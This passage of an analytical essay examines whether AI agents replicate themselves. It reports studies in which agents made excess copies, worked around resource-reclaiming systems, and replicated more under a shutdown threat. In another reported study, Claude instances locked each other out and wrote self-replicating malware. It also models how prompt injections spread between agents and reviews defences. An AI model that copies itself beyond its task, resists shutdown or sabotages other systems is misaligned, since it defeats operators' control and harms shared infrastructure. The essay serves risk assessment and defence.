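The researchers therefore measured risk by whether an agent made more copies than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 added two copies in each of its ten trials. Qwen 2.5 72B added an average of 6.6 and exceeded the required number every time. However, the prompt didn't specify how many copies were enough, and a cautious engineer might also add a few extra to an overloaded service.

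In the second job, an automated process kept reducing the number of copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available "despite these ongoing reductions". To succeed, it had to set up a new group of copies outside the one that was shrinking. This is more worrying because the agent was working around a system designed to reclaim resources. But the prompt had made uninterrupted service the agent's primary mission and hadn't told it to leave the reductions alone.

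The table shows how many of the ten trials in each job led to any replication, and how many led to too much.

| Model | Busy service: replicated | Busy service: too many copies | Shrinking service: replicated | Shrinking service: too many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
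| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Qwen 2.5 72B was among the worst models in the first task and never made too many copies in the second, while the Claude models showed the opposite pattern. The task and how each model interpreted it seem to have mattered more than a general tendency to replicate, which would probably have produced more consistent results.

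The "more than half" claim also depends on how one counts. In the first job, 14 of the 21 models made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. In the second, 11 did so at least once and eight in at least half of their trials. The total of 21 counts three models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the first job to see whether a threat would make agents ignore a rule. When the prompt prohibited using any of the cluster's resources, o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials instead of nine. When the prompt added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown and replacement, it replicated in three. The researchers interpret this as a concerning tendency to disregard limits when self-preservation is at stake, but the results with and without the threat differ by only one trial. They also write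 that the Claude models stopped replicating under the rule, but in their own results Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in all ten trials.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions another simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that its operators were shutting it down. Such simulations show that a model can come up with the idea of copying itself, but a setting designed around a shutdown makes that much more likely.

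Zhang and colleagues defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, and argue that many individual developers give agents direct control over their machines. They mention one case outside the laboratory, in which a misconfigured agent kept adding copies on a user's cluster. Unplanned copying could plausibly happen this way even if the agent has no wish to survive. An agent might add a copy because the service is slow, see no improvement because the fault is elsewhere, and add another.

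Even then, the copies wouldn't necessarily be replicators. The study counted the copies one agent made but didn't measure whether those copies made more. The number of copies grows steadily if only the original agent adds them, and it stops growing when someone shuts that agent down. If every copy also monitors the load and adds copies of its own, the number can grow exponentially.

### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

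Agents may also create copies because another agent is trying to remove their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model each had four hours to translate a program on a shared machine into a different programming language. None initially knew about the others.

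The agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic describes the sabotage as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Nobody had asked for malware, so this is a much clearer example than the Kubernetes study of agents writing harmful programs unprompted.

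It is less clear how much the programs replicated. None of those forms of sabotage requires a program to copy itself, though a spare copy would have let a program return after a rival deleted it. Shoch and Hupp designed their worms to replace lost segments in a similar way. A program that only restores itself on one machine does not increase in number, and even a worm that spread between machines would soon have run out of new hosts, because the experiment had four machines.

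Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and classified the runs by how they ended, so the results don't show how often agents wrote self-replicating code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. An agent that writes a replicator for a purpose may therefore remove it when it is no longer needed, if the agent can still find all the copies.

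In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They started background programs that checked the system 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. As in a retry storm, the programs overloaded the system because many agents had independently responded to the same problem in the same way, not because the programs copied themselves.

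Instances of the same model often make similar choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A sudden increase in self-copying programs could therefore come partly from many agents independently writing the same program.

### Whether copied models could evolve

Exact copies of a weight file can't evolve, so Hintze looked for ways to copy that would produce useful variation. When models made mistakes writing out his original genomes, the changes were either fatal or harmless.

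He then used a new genome that mutations could improve. It contained 48 lines of simple arithmetic, written as comments, which set the size of the next model and how it was trained. Damage to one of these lines changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. He deliberately made the first model poor at copying, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

Hintze ran a population of 100 such models for 16 generations. Each model could use up to 40 trillion calculations. The first used 15.6 trillion for training and another trillion for each offspring, so it could produce 24. On average, only about 1.3 of these were exact copies. The software pooled all the offspring and drew the next generation at random, which left at most 12 working models out of 100 in each of the next three generations.

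Two mutations allowed the population to recover. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of arithmetic. One made the model slightly larger and the other made it learn faster, and both helped it to memorise its genome. By the last generation, 92% of a working model's offspring were exact copies, and all 88 working models carried both mutations. Hintze had chosen what could vary, but the improvements came from random errors and spread because the models carrying them left more working descendants.

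In an earlier version, he chose parents by how quickly they replicated. One mutant barely trained its model, so it replicated very quickly. It took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Getting better at copying is a limited kind of adaptation, so Hintze also tested whether a lineage could learn a task. A string of 64 letters in the genome controlled the player in a simple game, where the goal was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At each step, software kept the offspring that played best, provided it could still reproduce. The lineage scored 47.5% at first and played perfectly after 107 steps.

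This worked because the genome included code that frequently mutated those 64 letters and nothing else. Parts that didn't affect the score deteriorated, including the mutation code, which eventually could no longer produce three of the 12 possible letters. In a separate lineage that carried 100 facts, 26 of the lines changed within 300 steps, because having the facts didn't affect which offspring survived.

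Random changes to the weights worked much less well. In this design, each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights with small changes, so no training was needed. The program also contained the controller for the block game. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Average scores among working models rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. Most mutations that changed the program damaged its copying code, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

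Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped mutating. In each, the same two stray characters had turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, so the program made exact copies. Selection favoured exact copying because none of the offspring carried a lethal change, but it also ended further adaptation. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

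An AI system that copies its weight file makes perfect copies from the start, so it would need some other source of variation to evolve. It could train a new model on its own writing, but this takes a lot of computing. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. After about two days of training on a data-centre processor, the new model could copy its genome well, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Each further generation would probably lose more.

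The models that can write a replicator are also much larger than those that can be reproduced this way with few resources. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Similarly, in Anthropic's device tests, the models that could complete the sequence were too large for the devices.

Hintze suggests a combination that would take less compute, but he didn't test it. A model could copy its weights exactly, then train the copy a little further on a collection of text that later copies inherit and revise. He knows of no experiment in which such a collection is inherited, mutated and selected.

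Agents may not need the extra training, because their behaviour also depends on their files. Suppose an agent copies its notes along with its weights, and one copy adds a better way of finding spare computers to its notes. Its descendants would inherit the improvement even though every copy had identical weights. As in the 20-hop runs with planted texts, variation would come from agents editing what they had received, often for a reason, and selection could act on the results. Whether new copies inherit such changes depends on the copying method. In the Kubernetes jobs, new copies would normally start from a stored template, so they would lose anything a running agent had learned unless the agent had saved it somewhere they could read.

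## How likely a chance replicator is to start and to last

Nobody knows how often a self-copying text would arise by chance among agents and keep spreading. But one can split the question into three quantities and see which of them published experiments can fill in:

expected lasting outbreaks = messages exchanged × chance that a message gets its reader to copy it × chance that the resulting lineage survives

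A lineage is the first carrier and all its descendants. It survives if it gets through the early stage, when a few failures in a row would end it.

Suppose agents exchange a billion messages, and one in a million gets its reader to copy it. That makes 1,000 lineages. If 990 of them have an R below 1, those will all die out. If the other ten have an R of 1.5, about six will last. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting the texts that get copied once isn't enough to estimate how many lineages will last.

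### Whether a lineage survives

R, the average number of agents a carrier infects, is the number of agents it meets, times the chance of infecting each one, times the share of agents without protection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, later carriers infected about half of the agents they met. At that rate, a carrier that meets three unprotected agents would have an R of about 1.5.

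The lineage may still die out, because the first carrier could fail with all three. Francis Galton studied the same problem in the 19th century, when people worried that aristocratic surnames were disappearing. A surname dies out if every son's line does, and a text dies out if every new carrier's line does. If q is the chance that one carrier's line dies out, the chance for two carriers is q², for three q³, and so on. Suppose the number of new carriers varies as counts of independent chance events do, which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Averaging over all the possible numbers then gives:

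q = e^(−R(1 − q))

To solve this for R = 1.5, one can start with q = 0 and keep putting the result back into the right-hand side. The first three results are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.36, which are the chances that the lineage has failed by the first, second and third hop. The results level off at 0.42, so about 58% of such lineages last.

The lineages that fail are usually tiny, averaging 2.7 carriers including the first, so a network could produce many of them without anyone noticing.

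Real spread may be much more uneven than this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which AI assistants with private memories read and wrote documents for their users. Planted instructions passed from an assistant's memory into a document, then into another assistant's memory. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, assistants infected early went on to infect an average of 1.3 others with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. Of all infected assistants, 53% infected no one, and the top 20% caused 69% of the infections.

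Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, which is low when a few carriers do most of the spreading. Throughout the table, R is 1.5 and only the unevenness varies.

| How carriers spread the text | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|
| Each meets exactly three agents and has a 50% chance with each | 24% |
| Poisson distribution | 42% |
| Dispersion of 0.79 (all four models in the simulations) | 70% |
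| Dispersion of 0.37 (Kimi-K2.6) | 81% |

The last row is a rough guide, since one assistant in the Kimi-K2.6 runs infected 19 others. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three.

Protecting just over a third of agents, chosen at random, would bring R from 1.5 to below 1 if the protection were complete. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested gave nearly complete protection. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested cut an attack's success rate by less than half, so more than three-quarters of agents would need it to bring R below 1.

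### What a null result can show

No one knows how often ordinary messages start to copy themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, model the spread of harmful behaviour among agents as an epidemic, but say their experiments can't estimate how often it starts naturally. On 20 ordinary tasks, agents in four model set-ups took a harmful action at most once. When told to continue another agent's half-finished harmful work, agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases. Agents that rarely start harmful work may therefore readily continue it, which would make starting a bigger obstacle than spreading. But the experiment didn't test whether agents passed the behaviour on, and 20 tasks are too few to detect a rare event.

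If no lineage starts in a set of messages, one can calculate an upper limit on how often lineages start. If each message has a chance p of starting a lineage, the chance of no starts in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n messages produced no starts, and observers would have noticed any, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 20 messages the exact limit is 14%, and for three million it is about one in a million.

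Agents on Moltbook wrote roughly three million posts and comments in 23 days, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no text there that clearly kept spreading. These data don't support the conclusion that fewer than one message in a million starts a lineage.

The search could have missed some texts, such as those that agents saved without posting about them. If a search finds only one start in 100, the limit from three million messages rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

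The null result also covers only lasting outbreaks, so it limits the chance that a replicator both starts and survives, not the chance that one starts. If R, the average number of new copies made from each copy, was below 1 for nearly every text on Moltbook, no lineage would have lasted however many started. This is plausible, since even texts bred to spread failed at the second hop on the researchers' imitation of the site.

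Finally, the formula treats each message as a separate trial, but many replies on Moltbook were formulaic. Thousands of near-identical replies provide much less evidence than thousands of different ones.

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported that during adversarial training of its models, prompt injections emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, with no effects outside simulated tools. Such training searches for attacks and favours those that work, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary messages would copy themselves.

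### Identical models and well-connected agents

A text that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose half of all agents run a model that ignores the text. If a carrier meets three agents at random, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75. But if 90% of the carrier's contacts run the same model, perhaps because each company uses a single model, R is 1.35 and the text can keep spreading.

For more complicated mixtures, Wu and colleagues use a table that shows, for one carrier of each model, how many new carriers of every model it produces. R is the largest eigenvalue of that table, the factor by which carriers multiply at each hop once the mix of models has settled.

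If all agents use the same model, many may also write the same text at about the same time, starting several lineages. If five lineages start in separate parts of a network and each has a 42% chance of dying out, the chance that all five die out is about 1%. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that shared models and prompts can make failures cluster, which their formula leaves out because it assumes independent starts.

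The number of contacts matters too, and so does how unequally agents share them. Suppose every agent has three fixed contacts. A carrier received the text from one of them, so it has two left to infect, and at a 50% infection chance R is 1. Now suppose half of the agents have one contact and half have five. The average is still three, but a text is five times as likely to reach an agent with five contacts, because it has five times as many links to arrive by. If the links are otherwise random, p is the infection chance and c is an agent's number of contacts:

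R = p × (average of c² ÷ average of c − 1)

In the unequal network, the average of c² is 13, so R is 0.5 × (13 ÷ 3 − 1), or about 1.67.

Well-connected agents are therefore good ones to protect first. In the 30-assistant simulations, each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. But in the study's smaller simulations, with 3 to 12 assistants, group size, number of contacts and other measures of the network hardly predicted how far the instructions spread.

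### Resets, other work and weaker texts

Resets limit how long a carrier has to infect others. Zhang and colleagues modelled a network in which, each cycle, every agent contacts five others and 5% of infected agents are cleaned, so a carrier lasts 20 cycles on average. Even with Kimi-K2.5, the least susceptible model they tested, about 95% of the agents end up infected.

That result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody seems to have checked against a real network. If each carrier contacted one agent per cycle and had a 50% chance of being cleaned each cycle, it would stay infected for two cycles on average. At Kimi-K2.5's 40% infection rate, R would be 1 × 0.40 × 2 = 0.8, and the text would die out.

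Shared files can make resets less effective. In one of the document simulations, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In another, a lineage infected no assistants for 23 steps and then infected five more. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a text is widespread, people may have to reset most of its carriers at once, or warn the agents, to stop it from coming back.

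Agents with other work to do often fail to pass a text on. The main document simulations used an attacker's server to restore the full instructions in each new document. In a version without the server, assistants that had the instructions in memory left them out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop, and about 65% at the second and third. If everything else stayed the same, that increase in omissions would reduce an R of 1.5 to about 0.8. An R measured at the first hop could therefore be too high for later hops, although the figures for those hops come from few documents.

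The infection chance of 0.50 is probably far too high for a text that an agent writes by accident, because it comes from texts that researchers bred and selected. The search for instructions that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 test runs. A search against Grok 4.6 had not met the researchers' standard after 571 runs, when they stopped because of the cost. If an accidental text had an infection chance of 0.05, a carrier would have to meet more than 20 unprotected agents for the text to keep spreading.

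A self-copying text that arises by chance has an advantage because it needn't do any harm. In runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, planted instructions infected at least one assistant 80% of the time when most of their goals were harmless, but 56% of the time when the goals threatened security.

### Which logs would measure these quantities

Most of the missing numbers are things that operators of agent networks could record.

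| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Messages exchanged | Every message, post and shared file that an agent reads |
| Chance that a message starts a lineage | Whether fresh agents copy messages drawn at random from ordinary work, and how often they write the same text without reading it |
| Contacts per carrier | Which agent read which version of a text, who wrote it, and when |
| Infection chance | Each agent's saved files before and after it reads the text, and what it then sends |
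| Unprotected share | Each agent's model, standing instructions and permission to edit its own files |
| Time before a reset | When a person or program cleans an agent's files, and whether the text returns |

Operators would also have to look for unintended contacts. Wu and colleagues ran two separate containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, with the default settings of a coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. One container could read a file that the other shared over their common network. The default settings of another system, Harbor, prevented this in the same test.

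Counting carriers isn't enough to estimate R, because some of them may have written the text independently. A steady 100 new carriers a day could come from 100 independent starts a day with an R of 0, or from 20 a day with an R of 0.8, where each start leads to an average of five carriers, including the first. To tell these cases apart, operators would need to know what each agent had read before it wrote the text.
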